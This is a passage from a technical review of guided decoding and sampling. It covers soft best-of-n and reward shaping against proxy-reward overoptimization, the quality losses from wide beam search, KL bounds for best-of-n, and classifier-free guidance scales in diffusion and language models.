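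The rate of change can also be zero at a low point, such as n = 26 in the counterexample, so a user has to check whether the method has found a peak or a low point. A larger limitation is that the method needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once with an AI judge or with a reward model that needs too much compute to run during decoding, but the threshold is then only as good as that judge or model. At large n, the calibration also depends on very few responses. At n = 100, half of the density lies above the 99.3rd percentile, which is about seven responses in a calibration set of 1,000.

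They tested the idea in three settings. In a mathematical example, the true reward rises with the proxy up to the proxy's 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. On a scale where the best response scores 1, best-of-n averages a true reward of 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, and 0.32 at n = 80. The peak comes at a divergence of 1.6 nats, far below the 10 nats that Mudgal and colleagues used as a limit.

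In another test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top responses, where they reversed the order. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

The most realistic test used small proxy models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs. A larger reward model labelled the pairs and also supplied the true reward. Hacking was more pronounced when the training labels contained 25% random errors and when there were fewer training pairs. In some runs the true reward declined from the start, so the best choice was no selection. In others it fell or stayed flat before rising at large n. Where hacking occurred, soft best-of-n with the right λ reached the peak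 and then stayed almost flat.

### Reward shaping

Wang and colleagues keep the guidance weight fixed and change the reward instead. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds to it. The reward provider chooses a reward between 0 and a bound B, and the language model responds with the tilted distribution for that reward. The provider tries to maximize the average of the original learned reward, which stands for the user's preferences.

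The best choice gives a reward of B to responses whose original reward is above a threshold and 0 to those below it. For each prompt, the threshold equals the average original reward that the guided model then achieves. Because the new reward stays between 0 and B, guidance cannot increase any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(λB).

With B = 1 and λ = 5 in the restaurant example, the threshold is 0.79. "Friendly" and "delicious" both receive the full reward, so "friendly" stays 20 times as likely as "delicious". Average quality is 0.75, higher than the raw scores achieve at any weight. At λ = 8, the threshold rises to 0.88 and only "delicious" receives the reward. Its probability jumps to 0.97 and average quality falls to 0.01. Shaping assumes the learned reward is correct, so it can exploit a scoring error more efficiently than the raw scores do. Wang and colleagues also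 found the hard threshold too sensitive, and in their experiments the reward instead rises gradually around the threshold.

They tested the smooth version on two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP, which draws on Reddit posts. For each test, they chose the weight at which the unshaped method did best before hacking began, and used that weight for every method. The table gives the average reward.

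| Dataset and base model | Unguided | ARGS | ARGS, shaped | Controlled decoding | Controlled decoding, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| SHP, Qwen3-8B | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 3.10 | 3.37 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama3-8B | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | – | – |
| SHP, Llama3-8B | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | – | – |

Shaping raised the reward in all six comparisons with little change in diversity or coherence. Wang and colleagues left out controlled decoding on Llama because it did not beat the unguided model even without shaping. Capping the reward at B was less effective. On SHP with Qwen3-8B, capping lowered the reward of controlled decoding from 3.10 to 2.96 because it removes the differences among good responses.

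The reward model that guided the decoding also graded these results. As an outside check, GPT-4 compared shaped and unshaped responses to 300 prompts per test, and the shaped response won or tied in 59% to 75% of comparisons. Because these rates include ties, shaping may have lost more comparisons than it won at the low end.

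## Why wider search can lower quality

Comparing more candidates gives a flawed scorer more influence even when the guidance weight stays the same. How much this lowers quality depends on what the decoder compares, and "width" can mean four different things.

| Width | What the decoder compares | What widening adds |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate tokens | The most probable next tokens | Less probable tokens |
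| Beams | Partial texts extended in parallel | Texts with a less probable beginning |
| Sampled blocks | Several versions of the next block, drawn from the base model | More ordinary blocks |
| Whole responses | Complete responses drawn from the base model | More ordinary responses |

Candidate tokens and beams are taken from the top of a ranked list, so a wider search adds less plausible ones. This doesn't happen with blocks and responses, which are sampled at random, so the hundredth is on average as plausible as the first.

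### Beam search without a reward

Beam search without guidance scores text by the model's own probability for it. A wider beam usually finds more probable text, which should be better if the model is good. Shaham and Levy (2021), in *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, tested widths from 1 to 320 on two translation tasks and one summarization task. They used BLEU for translations and ROUGE-L for summaries, both of which measure overlap with a human reference.

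| Beam width | English to French | German to English, letter by letter | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3 | 33.3 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 40.8 | 33.6 | 36.5 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 33.5 | 36.6 |
| 40 | 39.6 | 27.4 | 36.1 |
| 160 | 32.2 | 5.3 | 34.3 |
| 320 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 28.1 |

Widening the search raised the score by about one point at most, and large widths lowered it by far more. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows a similar curve for an English–German model. BLEU peaked at 10 beams, and with more beams the translations became shorter than the references.

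Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, computed the most probable translation of every sentence in an English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, it was the empty string. Beam search missed the most probable translation in most cases, even with 100 beams. They distinguish search errors, where the decoder fails to find the most probable text, from model errors, where the model gives a worse text a higher probability. Small beams worked well because their search errors kept the decoder from finding these worse texts. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Digging Errors in NMT*, therefore argue for evaluating translation models with exact search, so that search errors don't mask model errors.

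An empty translation can be more probable than a good one. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a good translation has a probability of 0.6, so the whole translation has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. If the model gives the end-of-text marker a probability of 0.0001 at the first position, the empty translation is nearly three times as probable. With 5 beams, the marker is very unlikely to be among the five most probable first tokens, so the decoder drops it. With 300 beams, the decoder may keep it. The empty translation's probability then stays at 0.0001 while every other text loses probability with each new token, until the empty translation ranks first.

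In open-ended writing, beam search typically fails by repeating the same phrase in a loop. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large and counted those that ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. This happened in 74% of passages with greedy decoding and 29% with beam search using 16 beams, compared with 0.3% of human text. Wider beams produced fewer loops, but largely because the texts became shorter. On one prompt, 64 or more beams made the model stop immediately.

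Beam search text had a perplexity of 1.48 under GPT-2 Large, compared with 12.38 for human text. The model therefore assigned the loops a much higher probability per token than it assigned to human writing, so better search would not have fixed them.

### Competing explanations

One explanation is length bias. Every token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below 1, so short texts have an advantage. Stahlberg and Byrne imposed a minimum length on the search and concluded that a bias towards short outputs was the root cause of the empty translations. The usual correction divides the log-probability of a text by its length. But *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) cites earlier experiments in which quality still fell at large widths after such corrections, so length bias is probably not the only cause.

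Other researchers blame the model's architecture or training. The softmax gives every token some probability, even an end marker that comes far too early, and a wide search can find these options. Shaham and Levy tested the role of improbable tokens by changing only the search. At each step they kept only the tokens that nucleus sampling would keep for a total probability of p, then searched the remaining texts exactly. Exact search did little harm when it could not use the improbable tokens. With p at 0.6, English–French BLEU was 40.6, only 0.2 below the best beam search. With p at 0.9, which allows less probable tokens, it was 27.8.

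Meister and colleagues ask instead why small beams work so well. They draw on the uniform information density hypothesis from cognitive science, which holds that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. The information in a token is its surprisal, −log p. An empty translation is very uneven because all its surprisal is in one token. A small beam prevents this by dropping any text that includes a very improbable step, even if later steps would make up for it.

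They prove that greedy decoding is the exact solution to a modified search problem. The decoder maximizes log-probability minus a penalty:

penalty = λ × Σ ( surprisal of the chosen token − lowest surprisal available )²

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not the guidance weight. As λ grows without limit, the solution becomes the greedy text. A version of the penalty for sets of texts gives ordinary beam search in the same limit. With this penalty, exact search nearly matched the BLEU of the best beam search, and translations with more even surprisal had higher BLEU. Without a penalty, BLEU on 1,000 test sentences was 36.4 with 5 beams, 32.8 with 100 and 14.7 with 500. With penalties of this kind, BLEU stayed around 36 at all three widths.

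Neither output length nor evenness of surprisal alone accounts for quality. Jinnai, Morimura and Honda (2023), in *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation*, let the decoder look one to three tokens ahead before choosing its beams. Deeper lookahead found more probable translations with less even surprisal, yet a depth of 2 gave the highest BLEU overall. Wider beams shortened the output, with a correlation of −0.92 between width and length, while lookahead depth had almost no effect on length (0.12). The main test covered only 100 sentences, however. Lookahead was also slow. With 5 beams, a depth of 2 took 54 seconds per sentence, against 2 seconds for ordinary beam search.

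### How the largest error grows

In guided decoding, a reward model or prefix scorer adds its own errors to those of the base model. The table assumes that these scoring errors are independent draws from a normal distribution. Its second column gives the average largest error among k equally good candidates, in standard deviations. The last two columns cover candidates that differ in quality, with a standard deviation half that of the errors. They give how much better than average the highest-scoring candidate is and how much the scorer overrates it, both in standard deviations of the error.

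| Candidates | Largest error, equal quality | True advantage of the chosen candidate | Overrating of the chosen candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.72 | 2.9 |

The largest error among k candidates grows slowly, roughly as √(2 log k) standard deviations. This formula overstates the error at these widths, giving 2.1, 2.7 and 3.7 for 10, 40 and 1,000 candidates. Going from 40 to 1,000 candidates adds only about one standard deviation.

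Token-by-token guidance multiplies any error in the guidance score by the guidance weight, and the base model's log-probability counteracts it. With a weight of 1.5 and errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the largest error among 10 candidates adds 2.3 nats, enough to make up for a token being 10 times less probable than another. Among 40 candidates it adds 3.2 nats, enough for a factor of about 26. Many tokens ranked 11th to 40th trail the most probable token by more than that factor, which may be why Khanov and colleagues saw little difference between 10 and 40 candidates. At a high weight, the extra tokens can be chosen anyway, as they were in Deng and Raffel's toxicity sweep.

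Noise in the scorer is not enough to make wider search lower quality, and the same is true of a higher guidance weight. As the search widens, the scorer overrates the chosen candidate by more, but that candidate's true quality also rises. Quality falls only if the extra candidates are worse than the first ones or the scorer's largest errors favour bad candidates.

### Overestimation in beam search for reasoning

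In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for the point at which wider search stops helping. They study beam search for question answering, where a scorer rates candidates that are each a complete reasoning step, about a paragraph long.

Their theory assumes that a pool of n candidates contains one correct step and n − 1 wrong ones. The correct step is better by Δ, and every score has normal noise with standard deviation σ. The highest-scoring wrong step gains about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) because it is the luckiest of many, whereas the correct step gets no such bonus on average. The bonus equals Δ when the pool size is

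n̂ = 1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) )

In the experiments, each of k beams produces k continuations, so the pool has k² candidates. The largest useful width is therefore √n̂, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | 2,981 | 54 |

Because the ratio is squared inside an exponential, a small improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search. Dalal and colleagues describe n̂ as a conservative limit for two reasons. Beam search keeps k candidates, so it loses the correct step only if at least k wrong ones outscore it, and real candidate pools often contain several correct steps.

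The second reason the limit is conservative is that the theory assumes widening the pool adds only wrong steps. This assumption also produces the decline. If every candidate instead has a 50% chance of being correct and Δ equals σ, the formula allows a pool of 2. But under the paper's noise model, the highest-scoring candidate is correct 50% of the time in a pool of 1, 63% in a pool of 2 and 86% in a pool of 16, so wider selection keeps helping.

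Dalal and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, which covers ten subjects in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. They used beam widths of 1 to 4 and two scorers. One scorer was the model's own perplexity on the text so far, where lower is better. The other was a process reward model, which estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. At width 1 there is no selection, so both scorers should give the same result.

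| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process reward | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Process reward | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Process reward | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

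Search guided by perplexity gave no benefit on Qwen and lost 5.4 and 3.9 points on the other two models. The same search guided by the process reward model gained 3.4 to 8.9 points. The standard errors at width 4 were 1.3 to 3.7 points, so no single difference is conclusive, but the process reward model did better than perplexity on all three models.

The results fit the theory but do not test its formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred the useful widths, 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for process rewards, from the accuracies. They did not find the width at which process rewards stop helping, because at width 4 one run on one subject took about a week on a single graphics processor. If the losses on Llama and Mistral are real, random noise is an unlikely cause. Perplexity may instead systematically favour some wrong steps, such as ones that repeat earlier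 text.

On one biology question, Mistral's search had 12 candidates at the second step. A path leading to the wrong answer scored −3.0405 and one leading to the right answer scored −3.0496, so the decoder kept the wrong one. In biology, the top two candidates scored less than 0.1 apart in 44% of 2,770 selections. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking these margins in a small trial run, since consistently small ones are a sign that the scorer cannot distinguish the candidates. But small margins do no harm when the top candidates are equally good.

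They also examined 25 questions that the model answered correctly without selection and wrongly with 4 beams. The wrong path always had the higher score. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a search for high scores would usually also find higher-scoring paths on the questions it corrected.

### KL bounds for best-of-n and blockwise selection

To place best-of-n on their curves, Mudgal and colleagues used this bound on its KL divergence from the base model:

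KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Many earlier papers treated this as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation describes each response by its percentile u in the base model's score ranking, as Khalaf and colleagues do. The best of n draws then has density n × u^(n−1), and its divergence from the base model's even distribution of u is

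∫ n u^(n−1) × log( n u^(n−1) ) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

This equals the true divergence if every possible response is so improbable that the same one almost never appears twice. A response with substantial probability covers a range of percentiles, and treating that range as one response lowers the divergence.

In a simple example, a model has two equally likely outputs and the scorer prefers one of them. Best-of-16 picks the preferred output almost every time, which gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the original model. The formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives 1.84 nats. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, while the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.693 nats.

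If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ = 1 in 10,000, that is 0.05 nats. Long responses are usually improbable enough for the formula to be accurate, but short factual answers are not. With Google's Gemma 2 on the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around n = 20. Published curves that use it therefore understate how much reward best-of-n gains per nat.

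Beirami and colleagues prove that the total divergence in blockwise selection is at most the bound for one choice times the number of blocks. With n = 16, the bound for one choice is 1.84 nats. For a 128-token response, the total is therefore at most 7.3 nats with four 32-token blocks and at most 14.7 nats with eight 16-token blocks. Halving the block length doubles the bound, while doubling n from 16 to 32 raises it by only about a third.

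With blocks of 32, the divergence is at most 7.3 nats, which is within the 10-nat limit that Mudgal and colleagues used. With blocks of 16, the upper bound is 14.7 nats, but the true divergence may be much lower and could still be within the limit. For the same reason, a method with a smaller upper bound did not necessarily move the model less than another method did. A small divergence does not guarantee quality either, since the gold reward can peak well below 10 nats.

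Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any single response by at most n, so a nonsensical response with a probability of one in a million stays below 16 in a million under best-of-16. Blockwise selection can multiply the probability by up to n in each block, so for n = 16 the limit rises to 16⁴, or about 66,000, with four blocks and to more than 4 billion with eight.

### When wider search helps

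An accurate scorer is the most reliable way to benefit from width. In the earlier table, where the scorer's errors had twice the standard deviation of quality, choosing among 10 candidates gained 0.34 and choosing among 40 gained 0.48. Halving the errors raises the gain with 10 candidates to 0.54, which is more than the gain from choosing among 40 with the original scorer.

Restricting the pool also helps, because the search then has fewer implausible options. Shaham and Levy tried a beam whose width changed at every step, growing when the model's predictions were uncertain and shrinking when they were confident. On the 13% of English–French sentences where the output used a partial text ranked sixth or lower, this beam scored 32.2, compared with 32.9 for a fixed width of 5. On the other 87%, the two scored almost the same, at 42.3 and 42.2. When they capped the changing beam at 5, so that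 it could only shrink, it did as well as the fixed beam or slightly better.

A decoder can also sample from the candidates instead of taking the maximum, as soft best-of-n does. As n grows, the output of soft best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution for its λ, so λ sets the guidance strength and a larger n only improves the approximation. If the base model's scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, a λ of 5 gives a divergence from the base model of about 0.65 nats however large n becomes. Taking the single best of 1,000 long responses gives 5.9 nats.

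Another option is to keep drawing responses until one passes a score threshold, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If 10% of responses pass, it needs 10 draws on average, diverges from the base model by 2.3 nats and beats it 95% of the time according to the scorer. Best-of-19 reaches the same win rate with at most 2.0 nats but needs 19 draws. Unlike best-of-19, rewind-and-repeat treats all passing responses alike, so the most overrated one gets no advantage over the others.

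Sampling also nearly eliminated loops in open-ended text. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled the 16 beams instead of keeping the most probable ones, the share of looping passages fell from 29% to 0.3%. Perplexity rose to 19.2, compared with 12.4 for human text, so the sampled text was less predictable than human writing.

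## Classifier-free guidance scale in image diffusion models

In image generators, the classifier-free guidance (CFG) scale, γ, plays the same role as the guidance weight but needs no separate scorer. As γ increases, images first match their prompts better, then images for the same prompt start to look alike, and finally their colours become distorted.

### From noise to image

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to predict the random noise that has been added to images at varying strengths. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise the network predicts at each step, typically over dozens of steps. Coarse features such as layout settle early, when noise levels are high, and fine detail comes last. A stochastic sampler, such as DDPM, also adds a little fresh noise at each step. A deterministic sampler, such as DDIM, adds no new noise,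 so the starting noise determines the final image.

To follow a prompt, the network takes the prompt as an extra input. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network both with and without this input by dropping it at random. At generation time the network runs twice per step, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

guided = unconditional + γ × (conditional − unconditional)

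If the network predicts 0.2 at some position without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a scale of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. The guided value lies far beyond both predictions, so the method extrapolates.

In this convention, the prompt has no effect at γ = 0, and γ = 1 gives plain conditional generation. Ho and Salimans instead use a weight w = γ − 1, so their w = 2 is γ = 3. All scales below are values of γ.

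An earlier method, classifier guidance, steered the sampler with an image classifier trained on noisy images. Ho and Salimans pointed out that this resembles an adversarial attack on a classifier, which could inflate any quality measure that relies on one. Their method guides the sampler without a classifier.

### The intended target

If the network's predictions were exact, the guided prediction for a nearly clean image would point towards higher values of

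p(x|c)^γ × p(x)^(1−γ)

where x is the image and c is the prompt. The same expression can be written as p(x|c) × [p(x|c)/p(x)]^(γ−1). It is therefore a tilted distribution, with the conditional model as the base model, log( p(x|c)/p(x) ) as the reward and γ − 1 as the guidance weight. By Bayes' rule, the reward is high when the image makes the prompt easy to guess.

Suppose an "image" is a single number. With the prompt, it follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. Without the prompt, the mean is 0 and the variance is 2. The logarithm of the target is

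−γ(x − 1)²/2 − (1 − γ)x²/4 = −((γ + 1)/4)x² + γx + constant

This is a Gaussian with mean 2γ/(γ + 1) and variance 2/(γ + 1). At γ = 3 the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.5. At γ = 7 they are 1.75 and 0.25.

The variance shrinks because each extra unit of γ multiplies the density by p(x|c)/p(x), which is also a bell-shaped curve. This ratio peaks at x = 2, so the mean moves towards 2 and away from 1, the most typical value given the prompt. Strong guidance therefore favours images that are distinctive of the prompt over those that are typical of it.

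### What samplers actually produce

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) prove in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that neither DDPM nor DDIM generally reaches this target with CFG. A sampler would need the noised version of the target at every noise level, but CFG adds noise to the two distributions separately and then combines them, which gives a different result.

They solved both samplers exactly for Gaussians with the variances above and means of 0. Solving the same equations with a conditional mean of 1 gives the means in this table.

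| γ | Target mean | Target variance | DDPM mean | DDPM variance | DDIM mean | DDIM variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.39 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.98 | 0.15 | 2.40 | 0.016 |

Both samplers overshoot the target. At γ = 7, DDIM's variance is a sixteenth of the target's, and its mean is above 2, which the target's mean never exceeds. DDIM's KL divergence from the conditional distribution is 2.57 nats, compared with 0.60 for the target.

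The overshoot can occur even when the target is practically the same as the conditional distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran also consider two classes that form well-separated clusters. Near one cluster the other contributes almost nothing, so p(x|c)/p(x) is nearly constant there and raising γ above 1 barely changes the target. Yet both samplers shift the cluster, and DDIM also makes it lopsided. The distortion arises at high noise levels, where the noisy clusters overlap and the ratio varies.

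Their main theorem describes what the stochastic sampler does instead. In the limit of very small steps, CFG with DDPM alternates between two moves at each noise level:

1. The predictor takes a deterministic denoising step towards the plain conditional distribution.
2. The corrector takes one step of Langevin dynamics, a small move towards higher density plus random noise. Repeated many times at a fixed noise level, it would sample the noisy version of the target with an exponent of 2γ − 1.

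At γ = 3, the corrector's exponent is 5, but one step per noise level is too few to reach that sharper distribution. The theorem doesn't cover DDIM, which is more common in practice. Bradley and Nakkiran also don't explain why the two samplers produce similar images when the Gaussian example predicts a large difference.

One proposed explanation for why guidance improves images is that a network's predictions are least accurate for rare images, and guidance keeps samples near common ones. In a small experiment with a learned model, unguided samples landed in the wrong places away from the main cluster, and a guidance scale of 3 nearly removed the difference between the learned and the exact model.

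### Edges, collapse and the exact distribution

In an early illustration with three Gaussian classes, Ho and Salimans showed that stronger guidance moves each class's samples away from the other classes and packs them into a smaller region. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) proved for such mixtures that guidance raises a classifier's confidence in the target class and lowers the entropy of the samples. For classes with hard boundaries, *What does guidance do?* (2024) proved that increasing the scale concentrates samples on the class boundary. In its experiments with unbounded Gaussian classes, some samples diverged numerically at large scales.

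*Angle Domain Guidance* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) connects this outward push to colour. For a class on the outside of the data, such as one at the corner of a square of four clusters, a guided sample always lands further out than an unguided sample from the same starting noise. Stable Diffusion 3.5 works on a compressed version of the image, a list of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels. On 100 prompts, the magnitude of these lists grew with the guidance scale, and larger magnitudes went with more saturated colours. The paper's remedy rotates the predicted clean image towards the prompt instead of extrapolating it, which limits its magnitude to √2 times that of the conditional prediction.

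An exact formula for DDIM's output came in 2026. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, show that its density is proportional to

p(x|c)^γ × p(x)^(1−γ) × exp( −½ γ(γ − 1) × D(x) )

D(x) is the squared difference between the gradients of the conditional and unconditional log-densities, summed along the denoising path that ends at x and weighted at each noise level by the rate at which noise is added there. Samples become rarer if the conditional and unconditional predictions differed strongly along their paths.

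One test of the formula used ten points spaced evenly around a circle. The condition made four neighbouring points twice as likely as the other six. The target gives these four points equal probability at every scale. Under DDIM with constant guidance, the rarest of the four was 0.67 times as frequent as the most common at a scale of 3, 0.37 at 5 and 0.10 at 9. The two points at the ends of the group nearly vanished. The formula predicted the sampled frequencies to within about 2% in total variation distance. The sampler used exact predictions, so network errors cannot have caused the loss of variety.

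Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, reach a less severe conclusion from a different model. They represent the images for one prompt as several clusters and the unconditional images as a single broad Gaussian, because unconditional models tend to produce poor images. Guidance then multiplies each cluster's distance from the unconditional average by γ, which exaggerates the cluster's features, and favours samples close to the one generated when the initial noise is zero. The second effect has a limit, so other clusters survive at high scales.

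Pfrommer and colleagues tested this prediction on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, with prompts whose images divided almost evenly between two variants, such as a subject facing left or right. As the guidance scale rose, the variant produced from zero noise became more common, but the other did not disappear. The test is approximate because starting from exactly zero noise distorted the images for some prompts, so they removed only the low-frequency part of the noise. The theory also assumes that conditional and unconditional images have the same spread, which they call unrealistic. Whether a variant nearly vanishes or only becomes rarer may therefore depend on how well the unconditional model separates the clusters.

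### Image quality and prompt match as the scale rises

Jiang and Ma tested a constant guidance scale on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1,000 prompts and only 8 denoising steps. The CLIP score is the similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the image. ImageReward is a model that predicts which images people prefer. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The diversity score compares 16 images generated from the same prompt. Real images had a saturation of 0.33.

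| γ | CLIP score | ImageReward | FID | Saturation | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.15 | −0.50 | 74.4 | 0.21 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 31.29 | −0.10 | 67.7 | 0.26 | 5.4 |
| 11 | 31.38 | −0.03 | 68.7 | 0.32 | 5.2 |
| 15 | 31.29 | −0.06 | 71.6 | 0.38 | 5.3 |
| 23 | 30.64 | −0.33 | 82.3 | 0.47 | 5.7 |

Even prompt match, which guidance is supposed to improve, falls beyond a scale of 11. Diversity rises again at high scales, but Jiang and Ma attribute this to colour distortion and artefacts that spread out the embeddings. The diversity score for text has the same weakness, since scrambled sentences also raise it.

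In *Classifier-free Guidance with Adaptive Scaling*, Malarz, Kasymov and colleagues (2025) used 50 steps and 10,000 images from the same model. Prompt match did not fall at scales up to 12.5, but it improved little above 5. Raising the scale from 2 to 5 increased the CLIP score from 0.306 to 0.318 and FID from 13.9 to 16.2. Raising it from 5 to 12.5 added only 0.002 to the CLIP score and 6.2 to FID. The two studies' FID values are not comparable because the number of images affects FID.

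The best scale also depends on the measure. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) reports the best FID on ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs, at constant scales of 1.2 to 1.5. A variant of FID that uses a different image-recognition network was best at 1.7 to 2.0. Both measures penalize lost variety, so their best scales are lower than those a user who wants one striking image would choose.

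### Varying the scale over the denoising steps

According to the theory, guidance does much of its damage at high noise levels, which suggests turning it off there. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues demonstrate this on a one-dimensional example with two clusters. A constant scale of 6 almost eliminated one cluster, and turning guidance off at high noise levels restored it. Turning it off at low noise levels made little difference but saved computation.

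They then searched for the best interval of noise levels, using the plain conditional prediction outside it.

| ImageNet model | Best constant scale | FID | Best scale in the interval | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 1.4 | 2.23 | 2.1 | 1.68 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.2 | 1.81 | 2.0 | 1.40 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 1.5 | 3.04 | 2.5 | 2.40 |

For EDM2-XXL, the best guidance interval covered only 6 of the 32 steps. The improvement came mainly from greater variety, with little change in the quality of individual images. Schedules that faded guidance in and out did no better than simply switching it on and off. The researchers consistently underestimated the harm of guidance when they turned it on or off at one step at a time, which suggests that the damage builds up over consecutive steps.

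The guidance interval needs tuning for each model and resolution. *Simpler Diffusion (SiD2)* (2024) found that the interval's lower limit, measured as the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, moves by about 1.5 when the resolution doubles. It also notes that autoguidance, which replaces the unconditional prediction with one from a weaker version of the model, can reach an FID of 1.2, compared with 1.4 for the guidance interval, but is harder to tune.

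Jiang and Ma derive a schedule from their formula. In the usual noise schedule, the rate β at which noise enters is about 200 times higher at the noisy end than at the clean end, so a constant scale acts mostly on the noisiest steps. Their schedule compensates:

scale(t) = 1 + C × (γ − 1) × (1 − a)√a / β

Here a is the clean image's share of the variance at step t, and C keeps the total guidance equal to that of a constant scale. Dividing by β evens out the steps, and the other factors reduce guidance where the image is almost pure noise or almost finished. The table compares the schedules on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at equal total guidance.

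| Schedule | FID, γ = 7 | FID, γ = 23 | ImageReward, γ = 7 | ImageReward, γ = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 67.7 | 82.3 | −0.10 | −0.33 |
| Interval | 70.8 | 110.9 | −0.26 | −0.99 |
| Jiang and Ma's | 67.9 | 74.5 | −0.12 | +0.03 |

The schedule widened the range of usable scales but did not improve the best FID, which was about 68 with or without it. At a scale of 3, the schedule did slightly worse than constant guidance. The interval's poor results do not contradict those on ImageNet, because keeping the total guidance equal required a scale of about 38 inside the interval when the nominal scale was 23, whereas Kynkäänniemi's team used scales of about 2 to 4.

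Malarz and colleagues found a similar pattern with a bell-shaped schedule that also normalizes the size of the guidance term. The schedule worsened FID from 13.9 to 15.0 at a scale of 2 and improved it from 22.3 to 21.0 at 12.5, with the same CLIP score.

### What carries over to text

The CFG formula also works on next-token log-probabilities, and some of the lessons from images transfer. CFG has no learned reward model, so there are no scoring mistakes like the "delicious" one to exploit. Over-sharpening remains, and more accurate models would not remove it, because it appears in the Gaussian and circle examples even though every prediction there is exact. The gap between the target and the output also occurs in text, because tilting each token separately does not produce the tilted distribution over whole responses, as with the token-level rule for rewards.

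Saturation has no direct equivalent in language models because they choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary, whereas extrapolation can push an image's numerical values beyond anything in the training data. Models that generate text from left to right also have no noisy early phase during which guidance could be switched off. Masked diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several steps, have a comparable phase.

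## Classifier-free guidance scale in language models

In a language model, classifier-free guidance (CFG) compares two predictions for the next token, one made with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerates the difference between them. The guided distribution is

guided(token) ∝ p(token | prompt)^γ × p(token | no prompt)^(1−γ)

Classifier-free guidance scores each possible next token by multiplying its probability given the prompt, raised to the power γ, by its probability without the prompt, raised to the power 1 − γ. Both probabilities also depend on the text written so far. In logits, this is the same formula as for images. At γ = 1, the second factor equals 1 and the model follows its ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, the second exponent is negative, so the rule divides by the token's probability without the prompt.

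Many papers define the scale so that 0 means no guidance, as Ho and Salimans do. *Progress by Pieces* (2025), on models that generate images token by token, uses exponents of 1 + s and −s, and *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey, does the same with w. Both s and w equal γ − 1. All scales below are values of γ.

### Why rare tokens gain most

Another way to write the rule is

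guided(token) ∝ p(token | prompt) × ( p(token | prompt) / p(token | no prompt) )^(γ−1)

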